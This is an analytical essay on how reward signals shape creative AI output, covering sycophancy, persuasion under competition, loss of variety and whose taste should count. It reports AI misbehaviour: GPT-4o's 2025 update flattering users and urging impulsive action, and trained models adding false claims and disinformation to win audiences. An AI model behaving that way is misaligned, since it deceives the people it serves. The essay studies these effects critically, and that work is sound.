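Larson's audience model was wrong about what people would find funny. But even a reward that accurately predicts what people will like can train a generator to produce worse output. Suppose a writer shows a chatbot the rocking-chair story and asks for an opinion. The chatbot could call the story moving and ready to publish, or it could say that the ending explains too much. The writer may well give the praise a thumbs up and the criticism a thumbs down, although the criticism would do more to improve the story. A model trained on those reactions would learn sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

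On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

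Changing how much a signal counts can reverse which answer training favours. In an invented example, frank criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, criticism scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40 per cent, flattery scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, even though neither signal has changed or become less accurate.

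OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

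OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company also reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases. But the episode is good evidence that a live test can miss a problem when it measures the same kind of reaction used in training, since even a perfect prediction of users' thumbs ratings would have supported releasing the update.

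OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These steps address the reliance on users' immediate approval by adding other judgments. However, a test for sycophancy can't detect other unwanted behaviours, and expert testers' concerns are useful only if the company will act on them when they conflict with its metrics.

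### Competing for an audience

Competition adds a reason to exploit people's reactions, because an honest seller may lose customers to a dishonest one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for the same Amazon product, campaign statements for the same political candidate, or social media posts about the same news article. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the competing versions and voted.

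In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict each audience member's comments. After text feedback, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their original versions. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for misleading or harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged:

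| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

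Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't include the material. After text feedback, the pitch included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone", which isn't in the product description. A shopper who reads only the pitch can't react to that error, because they would discover it only when the case arrives.

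The relative increases sound more alarming than the rates. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches in a test of 1,024 products. In the abstract, this rise appears beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Only two rates rose by at least three percentage points, both for Qwen: populism in campaign statements, which was already common, and disinformation in posts, which nearly tripled from about 17 posts to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell while the posts became more popular, so popularity and disinformation don't have to rise together.

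El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, so the gain seen with simulated shoppers held for real ones. Extra false claims appeared in 0.3 per cent of pitches, too few to explain much of that gain. The trained model must have won mostly by other means, such as a livelier style, and learned to make the extra false claims as a side effect.

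That is encouraging for developers, because checking each claim against the product description might remove the errors with little loss of sales. But the check requires a reliable description, and it would not catch populist rhetoric that contains no false statements. El and Zou call for stronger governance and incentives that make companies bear the social costs. They warn of a race to the bottom between competing firms, but they trained each model in a single pass and didn't study how rivals respond to each other over time.

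### Loss of variety

A generator can also produce stories that deserve their high scores but are nearly all the same. Suppose it responds to the neighbours prompt with the cushion story on almost every attempt. Readers who each see one copy may love it, but the repetition will disappoint an editor who receives fifty. A reward model that scores one story at a time cannot detect that repetition.

Researchers call this mode collapse. In a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting that Larson cites, more than 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that models often reuse the same character names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for several others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI help raised the ratings of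 people's individual stories but made the stories more alike.

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two outputs for the same prompt are identical. If output i has probability pᵢ, then

C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²,

and 1/C is the effective number of different outputs. A generator that writes the rocking-chair story half the time and the cushion story half the time has a C of 0.5, or two effective stories. If it writes the cushion 99 per cent of the time, C is 0.98 and it has 1.02 effective stories. Since two long texts are almost never identical, a developer would in practice replace exact matches with a measure of similarity.

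### Do raters prefer the familiar?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the people who label preference pairs. It argues that these raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias and links to established findings in psychology. It also reports evidence of this bias in preference datasets.

The exact solution for penalised training shows how a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose two stories are equally good, and the original generator writes one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If raters' preference for familiar writing adds α × log π_ref to each story's reward, training raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, and the more common story's share rises from 60 to 92 per cent. Because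 the stories are equally good, training has reduced variety without improving quality. Collecting more votes would not help, because the reward model would only learn the same bias more precisely.

If the cause is in the training data, a developer can try to recover the lost variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this does about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, or slightly worse. In one test with up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87.2 per cent of the possible answers with probabilities and 92.8 per cent without. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8 per cent compared with 92.4 per cent without.

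There is also evidence that preference labels are not the only cause of predictable writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. They collected 1,389 very short stories and measured how well a base model from the other family could predict each token. Fine-tuning on example answers, which uses no preference pairs, made Zephyr's stories 24.9 per cent less surprising to that base model and OLMo-2's 9.2 per cent less. Preference optimisation then changed these figures very little, though it still had some effect, since each family's own final model could predict the stories better after that stage.

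Other studies place the loss of variety elsewhere. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which the stage responsible varied by model family. The studies also differ in whether they measure how predictable each story is or how similar a generator's stories are to one another. Stories can be predictable without being copies of one another. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible cause of lost variety, but probably not the only one.

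### What happens to the judges

If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing as a judge. A generator trained on those judgments would become even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by asking the models at each stage of training to compare 200 pairs of stories from the other model family. When asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its untrained version's. For the pairs that differed most, the data can't rule out an increase of about five points.

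This result concerns model judges, while Zhang and colleagues' claim concerns human raters, so the two don't directly conflict. The result does suggest that a judge can go through preference training without developing much bias toward the familiar. The evidence comes from only ten prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, so larger judges might behave differently.

The researchers found a more practical problem with the word "creative". As a basic check, they had the judges choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but all five trained judges failed when asked which was more creative. The two untrained models passed both versions. Most of the trained judges chose largely by the texts' position, but one Zephyr model picked the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. It may have treated unusual text as creative, much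 as Larson's surprise measure did. Asking which story is "better" avoids this problem, but even then no judge reliably detected when a story answered the wrong prompt.

### Putting variety back

Simply asking a model for more unusual text may not produce it. Nik Khah and Bahreini told a Zephyr model to write stories to which it would give a probability below 10 per cent. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories, and the researchers suspect that it relied on stock melodrama such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.

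The researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, from 1.0 to 1.3. That worked in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged the writing. In a blind reading of four pairs, they gave the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the high-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one high-temperature story, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but the river is then described as missing from the map. The sample is tiny, and the researchers rated the stories themselves.

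Developers can instead protect variety during preference training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare answers if they are good, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. All of these methods need a reliable measure of quality, or training could reward nonsense for being novel.

Skobelev and colleagues found, however, that ordinary fine-tuning can restore variety with enough human data. They fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

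The paper also proves that a model's variety must approach the human level as the model gets closer to the human data. The collision probabilities of the model and the human distribution can differ by at most √KL, where KL is the model's divergence from the human distribution. A divergence of 0.04, for example, allows a difference of no more than 0.2.

The researchers didn't test stories, and the variety in human-written stories includes plenty of dull work. A generator that perfectly matched r/WritingPrompts would write unpopular stories as often as the forum's users do. Preference training is the obvious way to favour better stories, but it could reduce the variety again.

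### Unlearning sycophancy

*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* proposes that sycophancy holds back creativity, so removing it would make a model more creative. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, collected its answers to 400 prompts, and then trained it to make those answers less likely when it had not been told to be sycophantic. They gave little weight to the first 15 tokens of each answer, because otherwise the model could have met the training goal by dropping openings such as "You are absolutely right!" while still flattering people in the rest of the answer.

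To measure sycophancy, they gave the model a user's description of themselves, followed by a question of opinion, and counted how often its answer matched the user's likely view. They measured creativity in three ways. One test asks for unrelated words and scores how far apart their meanings are. In another, a commercial model scores pieces of creative writing. In the third, the small reward model trained on LitBench compares stories from before and after the unlearning:

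| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's view on philosophy | 94.8% | 43.2% | 97.1% | 83.7% |
| Distance between unrelated words | 81.6 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Creative writing score | 40.2 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Comparisons won against the original model | – | 88.2% | – | 70.5% |

Llama's fall is impressive because the training data contained no philosophy questions and guessing would match the user's view 36.5 per cent of the time. But on political questions, Qwen's rate dropped only from 79.5 to 76.0 per cent.

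The evidence on creativity is weaker. The win rates are high, but they come from a reward model, and the other two scores moved by only one to three points. A win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, so a small, consistent change in style could produce a high win rate. The reward model was also trained on human stories from Reddit, so it may not be reliable for judging machine-written ones.

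A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. In one control experiment, the researchers had Llama unlearn a different set of answers. Its score for unrelated words rose to 87.2, the highest of any version they compared, but its stories won only 4.5 per cent of comparisons with the original model's. The sycophancy training did reduce the similarity between each model's answers, from .33 to .22 for Llama and from .22 to .21 for Qwen. The researchers say they have not established that less sycophancy causes more creativity. No human readers compared the stories, so the 88 per cent win rate may not mean that the stories were better.

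## Whose reactions should count

Eighty-five readers out of a hundred prefer the cushion story, but the other fifteen haven't made a factual mistake. A developer who trains on the majority's choice has chosen a crowd to judge the work, but could instead have chosen a few literary editors, one particular reader or another AI model. The philosopher David Hume made the best-known case for qualified judges in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

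### Hume's true judges

Hume wanted to reconcile two common opinions. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right. The other is that some comparisons have a right answer. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal would sound as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume observed that tastes seem equal only when the works are close in quality.

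His solution was that some people judge better than others. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, a study of the essay, lists what a "true judge" needs:

- delicacy of taste, the ability to detect small qualities among many others
- practice in the particular art
- enough comparisons to know how much praise a work deserves
- freedom from prejudice, which includes taking the viewpoint of the work's intended audience
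- good sense, to follow how the parts relate and whether the work achieves its purpose

For Hume, the "joint verdict" of such people is the true standard of taste. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same cask. Both like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

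No physical evidence can prove that a critic has judged a story correctly, which leads to the standard objection. The philosopher Peter Kivy, whom Windsor quotes, describes it as a circle: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve good works. An observer can check for good sense and freedom from prejudice without asking which works a person approves. But delicacy seems to mean little more than responding correctly to beauty, so choosing the judges requires the very standard they are supposed to supply.

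Windsor argues that Hume can avoid this problem by using the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London, long after fashion and envy have stopped mattering. Works that last like this can be identified as good without relying on the true judges. Critics can draw general rules from these works and use those rules, like the key, to show that someone has missed a quality that he or she enjoys elsewhere.

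A developer could copy this procedure by showing candidate judges pairs of older works, one lasting and one forgotten, and hiring those who pick the works that lasted. Developers more often go by job experience, degrees or prizes, which mainly show that earlier judges approved of the candidate. If Csikszentmihalyi is right that gatekeepers decide which works enter the domain, though, a work's survival also depends partly on judges. The test of time also takes generations, so it can't be applied directly to stories a generator has just written.

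### What an average hides

A crowd's votes cost little to collect, and individual quirks partly cancel out. A publisher who wants to sell to the public also needs to know what the public likes. But someone still has to choose the crowd, since Reddit votes record the taste of Reddit's users, and adding votes together can hide a disagreement.

Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer plain prose and 40 prefer ornate prose. A shared reward model that fits these preferences scores plain prose higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts that differ only in style, every reader always gets plain prose. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model has nearly the same effect. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and both styles are equally likely at the start, the trained generator writes plain prose 98 per cent of the time.

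When 60 of 100 readers vote for plain prose and 40 for ornate prose, mixing the styles in that proportion satisfies fewer readers than always writing plainly. A generator that writes plainly 60 per cent of the time, without knowing who is reading, pleases on average 36 of the 60 who prefer plain prose and 16 of the 40 who prefer ornate prose, or 52 in total. Always writing plainly would please 60. Two reward models, one for each group, could satisfy all 100.

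But separate models help only if the readers differ in taste. The same totals would result if all 100 readers slightly preferred plain prose and each chose ornate prose four times in ten on a whim. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several judgments from each person, and vote totals like those in LitBench don't show who voted.

In *TASTE*, a dataset from May 2026, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues looked for groups of professional graphic designers with opposing preferences. Four image generators each produced a design for the same brief, and five designers compared every pair of designs. Together with a second group of five, they covered nine criteria, from colour harmony to accurate lettering, with 80 briefs for each.

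Zhu and colleagues counted how often the majority's preferences formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21 per cent of briefs, and they expected rival camps of designers to produce more. The actual rate was 6 to 15 per cent. They concluded that the designers share one weak order of preference, with individual noise added, so a single model should suit them better than several.

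That conclusion is too strong, because the test would miss a split like the one between plain and ornate prose. If three designers rank the images ABCD and two rank them DCBA, the majority ranking is ABCD and no cycle appears. Two such opposed groups would have made the designers' rankings disagree on average, but the rankings agreed slightly, with mean rank correlations between .10 and .22. Two groups with unrelated tastes could still produce these results.

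### Designers and popular taste

The same dataset shows how badly popular preferences can predict professional ones. Three scorers trained on popular image preferences matched the designers' majority choice in 49.9, 52.2 and 54.3 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The best scorer was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons. Six general models that could read both the brief and the images did no better, at 50.9 to 53.9 per cent. A small neural network trained on the designers' rankings reached 61.1 per cent.

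Zhu and colleagues compare these results with 74.1 per cent for a single designer, but their formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. By that measure, five people tossing coins would score about 69 per cent. The paper reports that the five designers were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of pairs, split four to one on 36.1 per cent and split three to two on 46.6 per cent. Those shares imply that a designer agrees with the majority of the other four only about 60 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. The small network therefore probably predicted the panel about as well as another designer would have. The popular scorers fell short of a designer by about 6 to 10 points, rather than the 20 or more implied by the 74.1 per cent figure.

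Expertise may not explain the gap, either. The scorers had learned mostly from photo-style images, and no crowd ranked the designs, so the scorers may have failed because posters need good lettering rather than because amateurs and professionals want different things. The study of imitated authors by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon is better evidence that their tastes differ, because both groups judged the same kind of passage. General readers mostly preferred the prompted models' prose, while trained writers mostly preferred the human writers'.

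Some developers keep expert judgments separate from audience reactions. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test covering visual design, brands, books and technology. Only experts' labels count towards the results, and developers may use audience engagement data only for training and analysis. This is sensible for measuring craft, but when a poster has to sell tickets, a designer's opinion is useful mainly for predicting what passers-by will do.

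### Experts on research proposals

Research proposals seem to suit expert judges better, since few other people can follow them. An unrelated benchmark also called *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the preferences of researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

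Overall, the experts hardly agreed. Researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards. When Baig and colleagues looked only at judgments that researchers had marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59 per cent before discussion to 68 per cent after it. Because these comparisons were always between pairs, the rise can't simply reflect one partner persuading the other, but it rests on only 65 to 76 comparisons.

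The researchers limited the benchmark to confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the lowest, about 41 per cent, is compatible with guessing.

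The models had difficulty partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, and its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

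A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether the comparison in *TASTE* is fair, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments and the models could not. The objection is reasonable, particularly because Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason. Discussion between models might raise the score further, or might only reinforce their shared errors.

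Other studies also find that experts often disagree when judging research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared strong machine-written proposals with proposals derived from published papers, and they were unanimous in only 5 to 12 per cent of cases. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives more reason to trust experts, because they picked out a weakness in AI proposals that also appeared in a separate comparison with later papers. In a blind review, they marked the proposals down most for their chances of success and least for presentation. The comparison showed that AI proposals often took up a research community's tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches it went on to publish.

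Research choices, unlike stories, can also be judged without relying on anyone's preferences, because someone can run the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model by how much computing its experiments need to match a human expert's result. A model that needs half as much as the expert gets a score of two, whether or not anyone likes its choice of experiments.

### One reader at a time

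Hume accepted that preferences vary somewhat with age, temperament and culture, as *Æsthetic Principles Are Universal*, a textbook chapter on his essay, points out. If two qualified readers still differ, there may be no reason to train a generator on the average of their preferences. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained separate generators of research ideas for different researchers.

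Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real requests. Two PhD researchers each rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three other language models, acting as researchers, scored them too. Gu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's scores. They then froze that model and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter generator, so the researcher didn't have to rate any more ideas.

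The generator's reward was

R = taste score − penalties.

Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language so that persuasive wording could not raise the score. Ideas lost points for excessive length, the wrong format and five faults: unfaithfulness to the literature, lack of novelty, impracticality, insignificance and incoherence. A model judge marked the idea for each of the five faults from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and a mark of s carried a penalty of (4 − s)/4.

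To see whether the reward models had learned individual taste, the researchers tested each one on everybody's preferences. These are the percentages of pairs that it ordered correctly:

| Whose preferences | Rater's own reward model | Reward models of the other language models | Reward models of the (other) PhD researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4 | 76.0–76.8 | 59.9–67.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9 | 83.6–91.3 | 60.3–71.1 |
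| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 82.7–90.7 | 60.0–71.7 |
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 54.4–67.1 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 80.0 | 45.8–62.0 | 74.6 |

For each rater, the reward model trained on their own scores did best. But for the two people, the advantage over the other person's model was only 1.9 and 5.4 points, so one model shared between them might have done nearly as well. The differences between people and language models were much larger, though part of that may come from the training set-up, since the reward models trained on language models' scores were also given a literature review.

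In the final test, the two researchers chose between ideas from their own generator and ideas from GPT-4.1. The first preferred the personal generator in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17. Random choices would produce a score of at least 19 about 10 per cent of the time and at least 17 about 30 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. The test also doesn't isolate personal taste, because a generator whose ideas were better in general would win too. A fairer test would compare ideas from a researcher's own generator with ideas from someone else's. Gu and colleagues report this comparison only for the three language models, which chose the other generator's idea in 3 to 37 per cent of pairs.

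General quality may have mattered more than personal taste. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the researchers trained one version without the taste score and another without the quality judge. The full version beat the one without the taste score in 51 of 76 comparisons and the one without the quality judge in 69 of 76.

Training a model on one reader's reactions also takes that reader a lot of work. Rating 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each would take about 133 hours. Gu and colleagues cite research on reward models that need fewer examples from each user. For example, a model can learn from everyone how to recognise qualities such as suspense or ornate prose, then learn from each reader only how much weight to give those qualities.

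A more basic limit is that many works have to be shared. A chatbot can write a plain version for one reader and an ornate one for another, but a magazine prints one text for all its readers, and a poster shows everyone the same design. A generator trained on one person's approval would also learn that person's blind spots. For example, a researcher who likes impractical ideas would get more of them if a general judge did not penalize impracticality.

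### AI models as stand-ins

Another AI model can rate thousands of stories, so it is an attractive replacement for all three kinds of human judge. Some tests support the idea. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, reports strong agreement between model judges and PhD-level researchers on 100 randomly chosen pairs. This result is hard to reconcile with the near-chance scores in Baig and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the proposals in their test, which may have made the differences between them subtler.

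Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models compare songs and music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. They gave 373 songs to six versions of audio models and 278 muted videos to 28 versions of vision models. Each model compared every pair of works by the same group, in both orders, and the researchers turned the results into rankings.

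They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from .137 to .427 for songs and from .470 to .769 for videos. These figures understate the difference, because W is higher by chance when there are fewer judges. With m judges, the average correlation between two rankings is

(m × W − 1) / (m − 1),

which gives −.04 to .31 for songs and .45 to .76 for videos. The models therefore shared a fairly clear taste in videos and very little taste in songs. Some of the agreement on videos is between close relatives, because the 28 versions come from only five families, but it was also substantial across families.

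For three of the groups, the researchers compared the models' joint ranking of the videos with their YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were .66 for aespa, .41 for Twice and .36 for Ive, and only the first remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Views, like clicks, are also a poor measure of liking. Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to rank the videos, so we don't know whether viewers would rank them as the models did.

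*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) suggests where a shared machine taste might come from. Parikh asked 102 language models to name a brand for each of 42 kinds of product and then, in a separate conversation, to recommend some and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand that models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. They most often named Nike for running shoes, Chrome for browsers and Google for search, but most often picked Brooks, Firefox and DuckDuckGo. People might also avoid the obvious brand when giving advice, and Parikh compared models only with one another, so this difference alone isn't evidence that the taste is peculiar to machines.

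Parikh followed three open models, two called OLMo and one called Tulu 3, through each stage of training. He gave every version a short list of brands and measured the probability that it would pick the brand the 102 models favoured over the one they usually named. Fine-tuning on example answers changed this probability little. Preference optimisation raised it by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points, although the training pairs contained almost no brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs, the favoured brand was named three times in preferred answers and once in rejected answers. The effect extended beyond brands. When that model had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5 per cent before any fine-tuning to 67 per cent after preference optimisation.

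Parikh suspects that the models acquired these preferences from the AI judges that decided which answers were better. Tulu 3 offers the most direct test, because GPT-4o rated all of its preference data. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu originally favoured, preference optimisation moved Tulu's choice 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 to 14. However, Parikh tested a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, and the OLMo models had no single judge to compare with.

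If he is right, a developer who uses a model to judge stories may also pass on the judge's preferences about things the stories never mention. Choosing a different judge might not help much, because models from every major laboratory made similar choices. The forty readers who prefer ornate prose could find that every generator they try writes plainly.

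## Whether a system can form standards of its own

A developer can train a generator on the choices of a crowd, an expert, a single reader or another AI model, but in every case somebody else supplies the standards. Jennings, who divided critics' messages into evaluations, corrections and criticisms, did so as part of a larger argument about how a system could develop standards of its own. Sceptics can always dismiss a creative program as an elaborate tool for expressing its programmer's creativity. To answer them, he argues, the program needs "creative autonomy", which has three conditions:

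- Autonomous evaluation: the system can decide how much it likes a work without consulting anyone while it reaches its verdict. It may collect and store opinions at other times.
- Autonomous change: the system starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how. Outside events may prompt a change, but no outsider may decide when it happens or whether the new standards are acceptable.
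- Non-randomness: neither the verdicts nor the changes are purely random. Some chance is allowed, for example to settle a conflict between two standards.

Autonomous evaluation is easy, because a programmer can write standards into the system or have it learn them from someone. Autonomous change is much harder. A program doesn't qualify if it always scores stories one point lower than its programmer would, because it only applies a fixed adjustment to the programmer's standards. A system that meets all three conditions has the potential to be creative, but it may never produce anything good.

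### Why one critic is not enough

It might seem that an autonomous system should have as little contact with people as possible. Jennings argues the opposite, since human artists develop their own styles while surrounded by other people's opinions. In his scheme, creator i keeps separate knowledge about each critic's standards:

Eᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ·, Eᵢ₁, …, Eᵢᵢ, …, Eᵢₙ⟩.

The dot stands for the typical critic, the numbers for particular critics, and Eᵢᵢ for the creator's own standards, which are empty at the start. The creator therefore has to build its first opinions from what it knows about other people's.

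If there is only one critic, the system's opinion is just its estimate of that critic's opinion. Errors might make the two differ, but Jennings expects the result to be a "fun-house mirror reflection" of the critic. The critic could also steer the system by giving it extreme and inconsistent ratings until its standards changed to suit the critic.

A generator with several critics can give some critics' opinions more weight than others. Suppose an editor would score the cushion story 0.9 and a blogger would score it 0.3, and the generator gives the editor's opinion twice as much weight. The weighted average is 0.7, which matches neither score. The generator still isn't autonomous, because it is only combining other people's standards.

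Having many critics makes a system harder to steer. Their influences may cancel out, or build up until one small change sets off a series of adjustments, so no single critic can easily predict the effect of a rating. But being hard to steer is a weaker property than self-direction. A system can be hard to steer just because it is complicated, and a company that controls all the critics can still steer it. Jennings leaves open whether changing without direct manipulation is the same as autonomy.

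### How borrowed standards could diverge

Jennings proposes several mechanisms from human psychology that could fill the empty Eᵢᵢ or change it later. They depend on affinity, his term for the creator's regard for each critic. At first, a system might have more affinity for critics who are nearby, similar to it or popular. Its affinity for a critic could then grow through frequent contact, or when the critic praises its work. Two generators with the same critics could therefore come to weigh them differently.

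The system also keeps a memory of past successes and must prevent their average score from falling far. Suppose a generator has three stories in memory, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. The highest score belongs to the cushion story, which an admired editor loved. The editor then attacks a very similar story, and the generator's estimate of the editor's opinion of the cushion story falls to 0.3, which would lower the average to 0.6. If the average may fall by only 0.1, the generator must find a basis other than the editor's opinion for scoring the cushion story at least 0.6. It might add a rule that favours endings in which a character's action explains everything. The editor never held that rule, and the generator will now apply it to other stories.

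A system can also acquire rules by oversimplifying its reasons. Its knowledge of a critic's taste may be stored in a neural network in a form it can't fully put into words, so when someone asks for its reasons, it gives a simplified rule. If it adds that rule to its standards, its verdicts will start to differ from the critic's, and the rule will stay the same when the critic's taste changes.

A system with standards of its own might adjust them to stay fairly close to those of several critics it rates highly. This would keep its work recognisable as part of the same genre.

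These mechanisms all respond to other people's behaviour, and Jennings concedes that human creators also change their standards on their own initiative. He offers the design as a sketch that "awaits empirical demonstration".

### DARCI, a program that judged an art show

DARCI, an image-making program from Brigham Young University, is an example of what a system can do with standards learned from people. *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, by Norton, Heath and Ventura, describes how it learned. Visitors to a public website typed adjectives to describe random images, and could mark DARCI's own suggestions as wrong. Software reduced each image to 102 measurements of colour, light, texture and shape. A separate neural network for each adjective then learned to predict whether the word applied. DARCI had 211 of these networks, with an average of about 33 positive examples per network.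 On images left out of training, it got 31 per cent of the known labels wrong, compared with 50 per cent for an untrained network.

DARCI doesn't draw. It starts from an existing image and searches for a combination of filters that makes the image look, say, lonely or weird. It keeps and recombines the filters with the highest scores, where

score = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I.

A is the networks' estimate of how well the result fits the adjective. I is 1 if between 20 and 57 of the 102 measurements stay close to those of the original image, and lower if the image has changed too much or too little. For example, an image with an A of 0.8 and only 10 close measurements has an I of 0.5 and a score of 0.65. The researchers chose this formula, and DARCI can't change it.

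*An Artistic Dialogue with the Artificial* (Norton, Heath and Ventura, 2011) describes *Fitness Function*, a March 2010 exhibition for which DARCI was the only juror. Visitors submitted images on USB sticks, DARCI scored them from 0 to 100, and those that scored at least 70 went up on a wall that had started empty. The researchers kept the two criteria secret. They were "phantasmagoric" and an invented adjective for work that the university's art museum would accept. Ninety-three people submitted 787 images, and DARCI accepted 145, or 18 per cent.

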